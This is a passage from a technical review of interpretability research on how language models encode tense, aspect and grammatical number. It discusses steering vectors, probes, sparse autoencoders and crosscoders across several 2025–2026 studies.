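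The main measure, efficacy, is the share of outputs that have the target tense or aspect, contain a verb and do not keep repeating themselves. For free sentences, efficacy for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen, but efficacy for aspect was only 66% in Llama and 51% in Qwen. In the tasks with examples, it ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Klerings and colleagues tried all layers and many steering strengths and report the best combination for each task.

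Adding the target direction alone worked well. Also subtracting the source direction made steering less effective, by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. The projection formula mostly avoided this loss.

The tense and aspect directions were nearly perpendicular, but they did not give independent control. Selectivity, the share of outputs in which only the steered category changed, averaged below 50%. Steering towards the past often changed the aspect too, perhaps because the push was larger than necessary.

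### Topic shift, strength and timing

Without steering, Llama answered one prompt with a sentence about a new policy on background checks for employees. With the past direction added, it wrote about the sun shining on the day of a wedding. With the present direction, it wrote a 25-year-old student's self-introduction. Both steered sentences count as successes because they are grammatical and have the intended tense, even though the topic changed. In the repetition task, steering changed "He has thought about this" to "He had not thought about anything else", which keeps the perfect aspect and has the intended tense but a different meaning.

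The study measured the shift by comparing steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which rates similarity in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average was 0.56 for free sentences. It was higher for repetition (0.69) and conversion (0.77), where having a sentence to copy limits how much the output can vary.

Llama needed a steering strength α of 5 to 25 and Qwen 100 to 250, because Qwen's hidden states have much larger norms and adding the same vector changes them proportionally less. The norms also grow from layer to layer, and the best α tends to grow with them. If α is too large, the added vector dominates the hidden state and the next word hardly depends on the context. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out this trade-off mathematically, including the limit of very large α.

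A fixed steering strength α also affects words unrelated to the category. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) avoids this for grammatical number by recalculating the strength at each token. It compares the model's preference for "are" and "were" with its preference for "is" and "was", then steers just enough to reverse the difference. The paper reports that this changes number agreement with little effect on other words. A similar rule for tense would be harder to write, because almost any verb could come next.

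Klerings and colleagues used a handful of sentences to examine how the location of steering affects the output. The table shows what Llama wrote when they added the past direction at different places. Without steering, it wrote "It is snowing." in both tasks.

| Where the past direction was added | Repetition | Conversion to present |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
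| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Every step of generation | It was a day… | It was a year… |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

Steering worked best at the token just before the verb, here "It". This makes sense because the hidden state at "It" determines the next word, and the tense is already set by the time the model processes "is". The main experiments steered at every step, which in this example changed the tense but also removed the mention of snow. The efficacy scores may therefore come from a setting that causes more topic shift than necessary. But the case study covered only three examples per task.

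Research on other properties also suggests that less steering can be enough. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma 2 away from toxic language at a varying share of token positions, and the text became steadily more repetitive and less predictable as the share rose. The best steering strength was higher when fewer positions were steered. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering OLMo 3 only at the last token of the prompt made it begin with "Sorry" and go on to refuse without further steering. Tense may need steering at more than one token, because the model can return to the original tense at each new main verb, whereas a refusal, once begun, determines the rest of the answer.

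Steering the whole prompt seems to disrupt the text more easily than steering the whole output. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest steering strengths it could use before the text broke down. For Llama, the limit was 80 when steering either the last prompt token alone or every generated token, but 5 when steering all prompt tokens and 3 when steering all tokens.

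Steering a model to write a story in the past perfect would mean controlling both tense and aspect across many sentences, and the evidence from steering other properties is discouraging. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for style traits and found that many worked much less well in summaries and emails than in the kind of prompt they came from. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent. Klerings and colleagues steered tense or aspect, never both, and took their directions from sentences with a single verb.

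### Past tense, or the word "was"?

The probes already scored above 0.9 on the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed input vector and no information has passed between words. The sum of those vectors is a bag of words, so a probe could recognise the future by "will", the perfect by "have" and the progressive by "-ing" without representing when the event takes place. The three tense clusters and four aspect clusters that the study shows for Qwen also come from the embedding layer. The directions may therefore track word forms, and steering along the "past" direction may simply make "was" and "had" more likely.

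Klerings and colleagues found that probe scores rise with depth, most of all for the twelve tense-aspect combinations, so context adds some information. Steering also worked best in the middle layers or later (11 to 19 in Llama, 20 to 24 in Qwen) rather than at the input. But they did not test sentences whose verb form doesn't match the time they refer to, such as their own example, "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", which has a present form and a future meaning. They also leave the link between "was" and "yesterday" to later work.

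In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used prompts that stop just before the verb. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". In 13 models without chat training, the year at which the preference switched from past to non-past was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The end of the training data is a sensible substitute for the moment of speaking, which a model doesn't have. When a system prompt gave chat models a different current year, their answer to a direct question changed 94.6% of the time, but the tense of the verb changed only 1.7% of the time.

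Van Adrichem and colleagues then looked for the cause in OLMo2-7B, using distributed alignment search. They found a single direction, at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22, that sets the tense of the coming verb. When they replaced one year's projection onto this direction with another's, the verb changed accordingly. Distributed alignment search can find effective directions even in untrained networks, but here it failed in a model with random weights. The swap also failed when the other prompt was "In summary there", which contains no year. It did work in the early layers with four-digit numbers that were not dates, so the direction probably reflects the number itself at that stage, and later layers turn it into a tense.

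This experiment is better evidence than any probe on whole sentences that tense can depend on a single direction when no verb form is present. It did not compare that direction with one that separates "drove" from "drives", so the two could be different parts of the same process, with one selecting a tense and the other recording it.

### Scoring steered text with a probe

Klerings and colleagues also used probes they had trained to find the categories to judge whether steering had worked. If the probes respond to something other than tense, steering could produce that instead and still pass the test.

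Klerings and colleagues limited the circularity of the procedure by feeding the finished text back into the model without steering and probing the resulting hidden states. The added vector could therefore influence the score only through the words it had produced. This is a stricter test than that of Li and Subramani, who classified the altered hidden state itself. The probes were also almost perfect on the 281 test sentences, and most of the published examples have the intended tense.

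The steered sentences differ from those the probes were trained on, which had one verb each. Llama wrote phrases such as "a 25-year-old woman who has been a vegetarian for 10 years", with two verbs in different aspects, so a single label is partly arbitrary. The study used a part-of-speech tagger to check that each output had a verb. Human judges, or a program that identified the tense of the main verb, would have given a score independent of the probes.

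*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) steers two Gemma 2 models along directions for tense, passive voice, clause order and other structures to leave a hidden watermark in their text. Steering lowered an automatic quality rating by 1.3 points in the smaller model and 1.9 in the larger one, compared with 7.5 to 11.5 for three established watermarks. The detector, which runs the finished text through the model without steering, found every watermarked text. But it measures projections onto the same directions that the system steers, so perfect detection shows that steering affected the wording, but not that the model wrote more passives or changed its tenses.

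### Tense in eight languages

*TenseLoC* by Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) examines past, present and future tense in Llama-3.1-8B across English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. Its probes read only the main verb, not the auxiliary. "Lack" is the same word in "We lack information" and "We will lack information", so a probe can tell the two apart only by what the model has carried over from "will". The probe may still be detecting only that the previous word was "will", rather than the future tense.

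Probes trained on one language worked best on other languages from the same family, and transfer peaked around layer 25 of 32. Transfer was strong among the Romance languages, though weakest for French, and mostly poor between Hindi or Thai and the other languages. Thai verbs have no tense endings, so speakers indicate time with particles and words like "yesterday".

Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested which parts of the model carry tense to the next verb. They gave it a sentence such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence up to "she". They added random noise to the input vectors of the words that mark tense, which made "ate" less likely, then restored the original values of one component at a time across a few neighbouring layers. Restoring the output of attention around layer 16 raised the verb's probability the most in all eight languages.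 The test used only five prompts per tense and language, and since "ate" already appears in the prompt, attention may partly be carrying the verb itself rather than its tense.

For steering, they used a sparse autoencoder at layers 15 and 16 and multiplied the activations of selected latents by five. Unlike adding a vector, this can only amplify latents that are already active, because an activation of zero stays at zero. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" by choosing the letter of one of three verb forms. The table gives the share of correct answers in English for the strongest settings.

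| Latents amplified | Past items | Present items | Future items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Past, layer 15 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Present, layers 15 and 16 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Future, layer 15 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The largest gains in accuracy were 11 percentage points, on present and future items. But the "past" latents helped three times as much on future items as on past ones. All four past latents at layer 15 are also listed as future latents, so they probably help the model match a verb to a time word, whatever the tense. The present latents look more specific, since they raised accuracy on present items and lowered it on past ones. When the team used the English latents in German, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on past items and from 0.60 to 0.72 on present items, but did not improve on future items. Other researchers have looked for latents that respond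 to tense in several languages at once.

### A matrix instead of a vector

A linear map, which multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, can move each word differently, as an added direction cannot. In the toy example from the first section, one vector turned "drives" into "drove" and "jumps" into "jumped" but failed on "goes". The map that sends (a, b, c) to

(7a + 6b + 9c, 28a + 3b + 36c, 8b + 19c) / 7

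gets all three right. For "goes", or (1, 0, 0), it gives (1, 4, 0), which is "went", and for "drives", or (2, 5, −1), it gives (5, 5, 3), which is "drove". This is not impressive with only three words, because a matrix can send any three independent vectors with three entries wherever one likes. A map is interesting only if it works on words that played no part in constructing it.

Xia and Kalita tested a linear map for each relation, such as singular to plural. To build each map, they took eight examples and calculated how small changes to a word's middle-layer state would change the model's final state. They averaged these derivatives to get the matrix W. For a new word with middle-layer state s, they predicted the final state o using o ≈ Ws. They counted the prediction as faithful if it led to the same most probable token as the model's own final state.

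Across 14 relations of word form in GPT-J, multiplying by W alone was faithful about 90% of the time, and adding a constant vector afterward raised this to 95%. The constant vector matters more for relations of meaning and general knowledge, where it raised the figure from 40% to 61%. The maps worked for irregular plurals such as "children" and "women", but less well for some endings that form new words. For nouns in "-ness", the top prediction had the ending in 7 cases and was only the stem in 35. In an early Llama model, the map for plurals was faithful 56% of the time across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

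Adding a vector without a matrix did not work in GPT-J, but this is compatible with the 94% and 96% that Klerings and colleagues obtained by adding one, because the two vectors were used for different things. In the steering study, the vector only had to make the model favour the past tense, and the remaining layers produced the right form of whatever verb came next. In GPT-J, the vector had to replace those layers and turn the middle-layer state for "child" directly into a final state that predicts "children". Adding the same vector every time can therefore be enough to choose a tense, even if producing the verb form takes a different change for each verb. Whether GPT-J relies on anything like W is unknown, since Xia and Kalita did not intervene on the model.

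## Sparse autoencoders and categories shared across languages

A probe for past tense can find only past tense, because a researcher has labelled its training sentences as past or not. The directions that removed number and steered tense also came from labelled sentences. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a model's hidden states without labels. Researchers then read the passages that activate each learned unit, or latent, to work out what it responds to. They might find a category nobody had thought to look for, or discover that a model divides a familiar one differently from a grammar book. Because an SAE uses the same latents for every text the model reads, researchers can also check whether a latent that is active on English plurals is active on French and Turkish ones.

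Sparse autoencoders learn their latents without labels, but someone then has to search tens of thousands of unnamed latents for the few that matter to grammar. Most researchers use labelled sentences for this search, so labels still determine which latents they examine.

### From a hidden state to a few latents

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a single entry in a small model's internal vectors that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such mixtures. An SAE is meant to undo superposition by describing each hidden state with only a few directions from a dictionary that has many more directions than the state has entries.

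An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the activations:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the hidden state, f is the list of activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b_e and b_d are constant vectors. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent and has length one. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results.

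Suppose the hidden state for "cats" is (3, 4, 2), the constant vectors are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by projecting the state onto that latent's direction. The four latents are invented, and their names are what a researcher might choose after reading examples.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Final activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Animal | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
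| Past tense | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Question | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.2 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative score for "question". The small score for "past tense" is interference, since four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions. If the "past tense" latent stayed active, the decoder would produce (3, 4.48, 1.36). Keeping only the two highest scores gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which is the original state.

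An SAE that keeps a fixed number k of the highest scores is called a TopK SAE. An older way to keep activations sparse is to penalise them during training:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small. With λ = 1, the best activation for "plural noun" in the example is 4.5, because lowering it from 5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.5. Brinkmann and colleagues used a gated SAE, which avoids most of this shrinkage by computing separately which latents are active and how strongly. A third design, JumpReLU, sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

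Nothing in the loss refers to grammar, so a latent that helps to rebuild hidden states need not match any linguistic category.

### One latent for many languages

Brinkmann and colleagues asked whether models share grammatical categories across languages. They compared two models from 2024. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that was more than 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. For each model, they trained an SAE on the hidden states after layer 16, the middle layer. Each SAE had eight times as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions.

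The researchers trained the SAEs on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so they checked how well the Llama SAE handled other languages. They replaced the model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0% is its performance with the states set to zero and 100% is its performance when left unchanged. It scored 93% for English and French, 85% for Turkish and 81% for Chinese.

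To connect latents with categories, they trained a linear probe for each category in each language, such as tense in German. The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection of sentences annotated by linguists, and each probe's input was the sum of a sentence's hidden states. They then estimated how strongly each latent influenced the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential latents for each probe.

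Overlap was the number of latents common to the languages' lists divided by the number that appear in any of them, and it reached 50% for some categories. At that level, two lists of 32 latents would share about 21. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. This is surprising, because languages often assign different genders to words for the same thing. For example, the word for "bridge" is masculine in French ("le pont") and feminine in German ("die Brücke"). A latent that helps to identify gender in both languages must therefore reflect the grammar of the words rather than the things they describe.

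The overlap was about the same in Llama and Aya for all but a few categories. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model can develop shared grammatical categories without a balanced mixture of languages, provided it is trained on enough text. They add that the shared categories of a mostly English model are probably biased towards English grammar.

Next they removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages and tested the probes again. Average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. When they removed only the quarter of these latents shared by the most languages, accuracy fell to 64%. Some loss was inevitable, since they had selected the latents for their influence on the probes, but a small group that is influential in many languages accounts for nearly all of it. Both figures measure only the probes' accuracy, so they don't show how removing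 these latents affects the text that Llama writes.

The SAE's training data may also inflate the overlap. An SAE trained mostly on English has few examples from which to learn a direction that matters only in Turkish, so it represents Turkish sentences largely with latents that are also useful for English. Even if Llama had a separate direction for Turkish plurals, this SAE might not have a latent for it.

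The latents are also less specific than their labels. Two different grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average, but masculine and singular shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words express gender and number together. French "il", for instance, is both masculine and singular, and changing either changes the word.

### Changing a translation with one latent

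To test whether the latents affect a model's output, Brinkmann and colleagues had the model translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They tried to change present to past, masculine to feminine or singular to plural, leaving out gender in Turkish, which does not mark it. For each change, they picked the multilingual latent whose examples were easiest to interpret.

At every step of generation, they set this latent to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for it. They left the other latents alone and kept the reconstruction error, the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild. They applied the change only to the latest token, because changing more positions led to broken text.

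Each setting had 64 examples. A translation counted as changed if the probe gave it a different label from the translation produced without the intervention. Like Klerings and colleagues, the group probed the finished text in a fresh run without the intervention. Intervening on one latent was often enough to change the label, though for some categories it often was not. Probes for categories other than the targeted one rarely gave a different label.

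This evidence is stronger than the ablation results because it concerns the model's output, but it still depends on the probes that selected the latents. The best multiple differed between categories and languages, and some settings made the model repeat a token endlessly. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. They suspect that recognising a category and producing it are partly different processes, which would also explain why Klerings and colleagues found aspect much easier to decode than to steer.

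### Latents for a single language

A model with shared grammatical categories must still keep track of which language it is writing. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents that carry this information in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same sentences translated into ten languages. A latent's score for a language was its average activation in that language minus its average in the other nine. One latent in Gemma had an average activation of 16.51 in Chinese, 4.69 in Japanese, 2.49 in Korean, and zero in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, so its score for Chinese was about 15.4. A random latent scored close to zero.

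Deng and colleagues tested whether such a latent responds only to the characters or spellings of a language. They used sentences that switch language at the last word, such as a Spanish sentence that ends in a French or Korean noun. The Spanish latent was more active on the foreign noun after a Spanish beginning than when the noun stood alone, though less active than on a Spanish noun. The latent for the noun's own language became less active after the Spanish beginning. Both effects were stronger in deeper layers, and stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The latents therefore respond partly to the language of the surrounding sentence.

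Removing a language's two highest-scoring latents made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but affected other languages far less. In some layers, removing two French latents together worsened French predictions by more than the sum of their separate effects. It also worsened Spanish predictions somewhat, because one of the two was among the top Spanish latents in several layers. Unlike the first ablation by Brinkmann and colleagues, this experiment measured the model's own predictions.

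Deng and colleagues also used the latents to decide where to steer a model. A standard method makes a model continue a French text in Japanese by adding a vector at every token. They added it only where the French latents were active, which let them steer three layers instead of one, in most cases with less damage to other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of texts that continued in the intended language rose from 85.7% to 97.0% in the Spanish experiments but fell from 88.4% to 78.0% in the Thai ones.

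In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched all the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded how often each latent was active in each of 15 languages, rescaled these frequencies p₁, p₂, … to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is low when a latent is active mainly in one language. With three languages, it is 0.64 if the rescaled frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.10 if they are equal. The latent also had to be active on more than 10% of the language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts, and its frequency in every other language had to be less than half its frequency in that one. Of about two million latents, 540 met these conditions.

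Most of the 540 were in the middle and late layers, while latents shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits an existing account in which early layers turn words into a representation common to many languages and late layers turn it back into the words of one language. Brinkmann and colleagues' result on shared grammar may not extend as well to other layers, because they examined only layer 16 of 32, near where this account predicts the most sharing.

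A latent for one language may represent something narrower than the language. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from examples. The description of one English latent in the last layer mentions filler words, hesitations and dialogue, and its example is a transcribed conversation. The description of another mentions numbers, dates and formal or factual writing, and its example comes from a report on government agencies. These latents seem to distinguish styles of English as well as English from other languages. However, the descriptions are only moderately reliable. When another model used them to predict where a latent would be active, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

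### From a plural noun to a plural verb

Samuel Marks and colleagues studied how latents affect one another using sparse feature circuits, which are diagrams that connect SAE latents to the later latents they influence and finally to the model's output. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) built on this work and reused its agreement sentences. They traced number along the whole path from noun to verb in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model from 2023, and checked part of the result on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

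The sentences stop just before the verb:

- "The man in the park": the verb agrees with "man" across a phrase.
- "The man that the dog sees": the verb agrees with "man" across a whole clause.
- "The man that the dog": the verb agrees with the nearer noun, "dog".

They trained TopK SAEs on what each attention and MLP sublayer adds to the residual stream, so that they could trace each latent to the sublayer that produced it. They also trained SAEs on the vocabulary's input vectors and on the output vectors used to score the next token.

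To measure the model's choice of verb form, they compared 367 pairs such as "says" and "say". They used many pairs because a latent that favours "is" over "are" could be connected with the progressive ("is driving") as well as with number. They scored each sentence across the pairs using the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's, giving less weight to verbs that were unlikely in the sentence. They then swapped the value of one latent between the singular and plural versions of a sentence and measured the latent's strength as the fraction of the score difference that the swap produced. For example, if the score is 2 for "The man in the park" and −2 for "The men in the park", and replacing one latent in the plural version raises that version's score to 0, the strength is 0.5.

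The path begins in the input vectors of words like "men", which contain plural latents. The MLP in the first layer turns these into further plural latents at the noun. Attention then copies the information to the last token before the verb. In sentences like "The men that the dog sees", one attention head in the last layer carries more than half of the main plural-noun latent's effect on a latent for plural verbs. At the output, the path mainly suppresses a latent that favours singular verbs such as "is" and "includes". Other latents promote plural verbs directly, but they matter less. Pythia-70M therefore produces singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppresses this default.

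A second route passes through the token after the subject, such as "that". There, a singular latent and a plural latent have opposing effects on another latent for plural verbs. When the subject is plural, the plural-verb latent becomes active on every following token of the clause, even where it is unhelpful. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the information that "boys" is plural is already present and makes a plural verb more likely. Removing the plural-verb latent from the last token strengthened the preference for a singular verb. This explains one kind of attractor error in terms of identifiable parts of the model, which the removal experiments on BERT could not do.

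Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain how attention finds the subject. They expected the vectors that attention compares, called queries and keys, to share a latent for "subject". But when they removed the latents of their SAE for these vectors one at a time, the effect they were tracing fell by more than half for 11.04% of the latents, compared with 11.62% of random directions. The SAE was no better than chance, and they abandoned this part of the analysis.

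They were more successful at the output. The latent for plural verbs promotes "are", "have" and "do" in English, "são" in Portuguese, "sont" in French and "hanno" in Italian. This agrees with the finding on shared categories in larger models, and the evidence comes from the vectors that determine the next word rather than from a probe.

### Is only the plural marked?

Nearly all the noun latents that affected agreement were more active on plural nouns than on singular nouns. The table gives the strongest such latent in each model's input vectors. In each cell, the first number is the strength when a plural noun receives the latent's singular value, and the second is the strength when a singular noun receives its plural value.

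| Model | "in the park" | "that the dog sees" | "that the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Removing the plural latent moves the model much of the way towards a singular verb, and in one case slightly beyond the value for a singular noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that number is privative in these models, meaning that only plural nouns are marked. Exceptions included a singular latent in Llama that affected agreement with the nearer noun, and some singular noun latents in Pythia that were found with a set of longer sentences. Adding the plural latent also had a larger effect than removing it in Llama, whereas the other two models showed the reverse.

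SAEs may be biased towards this result. Suppose a model marks both values, so that "cat" is c + s and "cats" is c + p, where c is what the two words share. An SAE could include s in the latents for individual nouns or in its constant vector, and learn a single latent for the difference, p − s. Singular nouns would then need no latent for number, and the sparsity rule favors using fewer latents. Removing p − s from "cats" would leave c + s, or "cat", so the removal experiment would have the same outcome. The study shows that a plural mark alone is enough to describe how these models handle number in most of the sentences, but it does not rule out a singular mark that the SAEs included in the noun latents or the constant vector.

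Pythia also had several plural latents where a linguist would expect one. One was most active on words for people, such as "voters" and "children", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "pipes", and a third on words connected with art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "churches". A labelled set of singular and plural nouns would not have revealed this division. But the latents are not independent. In sentences like "The man that the dog sees", the strengths of the eight latents that mattered add up to 3.6, when they should add up to about 1 if their contributions were separate. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split single properties into several latents. The two larger models had fewer latents for grammatical number, and one was dominant in each model.

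### A latent that works but is not used, and a misleading shortcut

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in Pythia's fifth layer that can be used to control verb number, but that the model does not use for agreement in the construction they studied. When they set it to a high value on the last token of sentences like "The dogs that the cat sees", the model strongly and consistently favoured plural verbs. But the latent's natural activations in the same sentences depended on the number of the nearer noun, "cat", and not on the number of "dogs", the subject of the coming verb.

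This is a real example of the dormant pathway illustrated earlier with the invented two-entry state. It also limits what steering experiments can show, including the translation experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues. Solinsky and Pakhomov came to require evidence both that changing a latent changes the verb and that its ordinary activations clearly separate singular from plural sentences.

They also warn about how researchers search for latents. Patching tens of thousands of latents one by one is slow, so many studies estimate the effects from a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a latent. The estimate is the gradient times the size of the full change, so it is accurate only if the gradient stays the same throughout. Suppose a latent has no effect on a later layer until its activation exceeds 2, and each unit above 2 adds 1 to the effect. At an activation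 of 0 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of raising the activation to 5 is 0, but the actual effect is 3.

These errors made the gradient search miss important latents. For "The man in the park", it found three plural latents in Pythia's first layer. For "The man that the dog", it found only one of the three, although the other two also had strong effects on that phrase when Solinsky and Pakhomov patched them fully. In the larger models, the search missed important latents in the input vectors, so the researchers tested all 16,384 latents for Gemma and all 32,768 for Llama directly.

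Brinkmann and colleagues used an estimate called integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between the old value and the new one. In the invented example, the slope is 0 for the first 40% of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the exact average is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is correct. Averaging makes their lists of 32 latents more trustworthy than a single gradient would, but the lists are still estimates.

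### When agreement latents appear in training

Separately trained SAEs number their latents differently and may divide up the hidden states in different ways, which makes it hard to follow a latent through a model's training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, solved this with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several saved copies, or checkpoints, of a model. For three checkpoints, it computes

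f = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the hidden states of the same token in the three copies. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a latent can help to rebuild the hidden states of all three copies or of only one.

They again used integrated gradients to estimate how much setting each latent to zero would reduce a checkpoint's preference for the correct verb form. A latent's relative importance at a checkpoint is the size of this effect there divided by the sum of its sizes at all three checkpoints. The effects are on the model's own choice of verb, not on a probe's output.

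In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion. The model learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" earlier than agreement across a distracting clause. The table shows the relative importance of some latents at three points in training.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
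|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, like "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early latents tend to respond to particular words and word parts, and later ones to whole classes of words. New latents kept appearing long after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can reorganise how it handles agreement without getting better at it. OLMo-1B followed a similar course over a longer training run. Each score compares a latent's importance only with its own importance at other points in training. The preposition latent's score of 0.99 means that it mattered almost exclusively at the end, but its influence could still have been small. Researchers described the latents by reading the examples that activated them most,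 a method that Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective.

Li and Subramani found that inflection was easy to decode from the earliest checkpoints they examined. But the crosscoder results suggest that this may not show when a model learns a category. A probe could be accurate using only latents for individual word forms, long before the model has a latent for plural nouns as a class.

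Bayazit and colleagues also followed latents across languages during the training of BLOOM-1B, an openly available multilingual model from 2022. After 6 billion tokens, many latents were specific to one language, such as one that responded to the main verb of English sentences, while most of those shared across languages responded to punctuation. Later checkpoints used more shared latents, including one for proper names in six languages. But a latent for relative pronouns, active on "that", "who", "que" and the Arabic equivalent, was already about as important after 6 billion tokens as at the end of training.

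To measure sharing, they compared the ten latents that most affected number agreement in each language. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared far fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. Hindi's most influential latents carried more information about the object and aspect. This fits Hindi grammar, where the verb agrees with the subject in some aspects and with the object in others.

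These results suggest less shared grammar than those from Llama and Aya, where the 23 languages tested also included Hindi and Arabic. Llama and Aya have about eight billion parameters, compared with about one billion here, and larger models may share more. The studies also measured different things. Brinkmann and colleagues ranked latents by their effect on probes that read whole sentences, whereas Bayazit and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the model's prediction of the next verb. A latent can help a probe recognise a plural in Hindi without helping the model choose the Hindi verb form, so part of the extra sharing in Llama and Aya may come from recognising number rather than producing agreement.

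## A survey of 145 linguistic phenomena with sparse autoencoders

Most of the experiments so far concern agreement and tense, which are easy to score. Jing and colleagues tried to cover a much wider range with a method called LinguaLens. They took 145 phenomena from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, and looked for SAE latents that respond to each. The list includes the plural and the passive, but also metaphor, politeness and turn-taking in conversation.

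They used existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, one for each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. These are TopK SAEs that keep 128 latents active per token. One of the paper's examples includes latent 248,593, which suggests that each layer has about a quarter of a million latents.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one phenomenon

For each phenomenon, the researchers assembled 50 sentences that contain it and made the smallest edit to each that would remove it, producing 50 pairs. For example, they paired "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which has no linking verb (a verb such as "be" or "seem" that connects a subject to a description). They wrote five pairs by hand, used language models to expand them to 50, and corrected the results. Volunteers who had built the data for one language then reviewed the data for the other.

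The edit is supposed to keep the meaning, so that both sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances. The grandmother pair comes close to this, but a past-tense pair can't, because "She drove her car" and "She drives her car" are about different times. A latent that separates them may be responding to either the verb form or past time. Plurals and causal links raise the same problem, because removing them changes what the sentence claims.

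When an edit preserves a sentence's meaning, it tests only the form. One Chinese pair for the causative construction translates as "Strict training made the athletes improve their results" and "The athletes improved their results through strict training". The training is the cause in both sentences, so a latent that distinguishes them responds to a construction with a verb like "make", not to causation.

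Some published counterparts are also ungrammatical, which violates the group's guidelines. For example, "He was able to stabilize the situation" becomes "He was able to stable the situation", and "these books" becomes "these book". A latent could separate such pairs by responding to well-formed phrases. Wang and colleagues found that a probe can predict grammaticality from the hidden states of the same model.

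### Scoring how well a latent follows a phenomenon

To score a latent, Jing and colleagues first decide whether it is on or off in each sentence. They then calculate two probabilities over the pairs:

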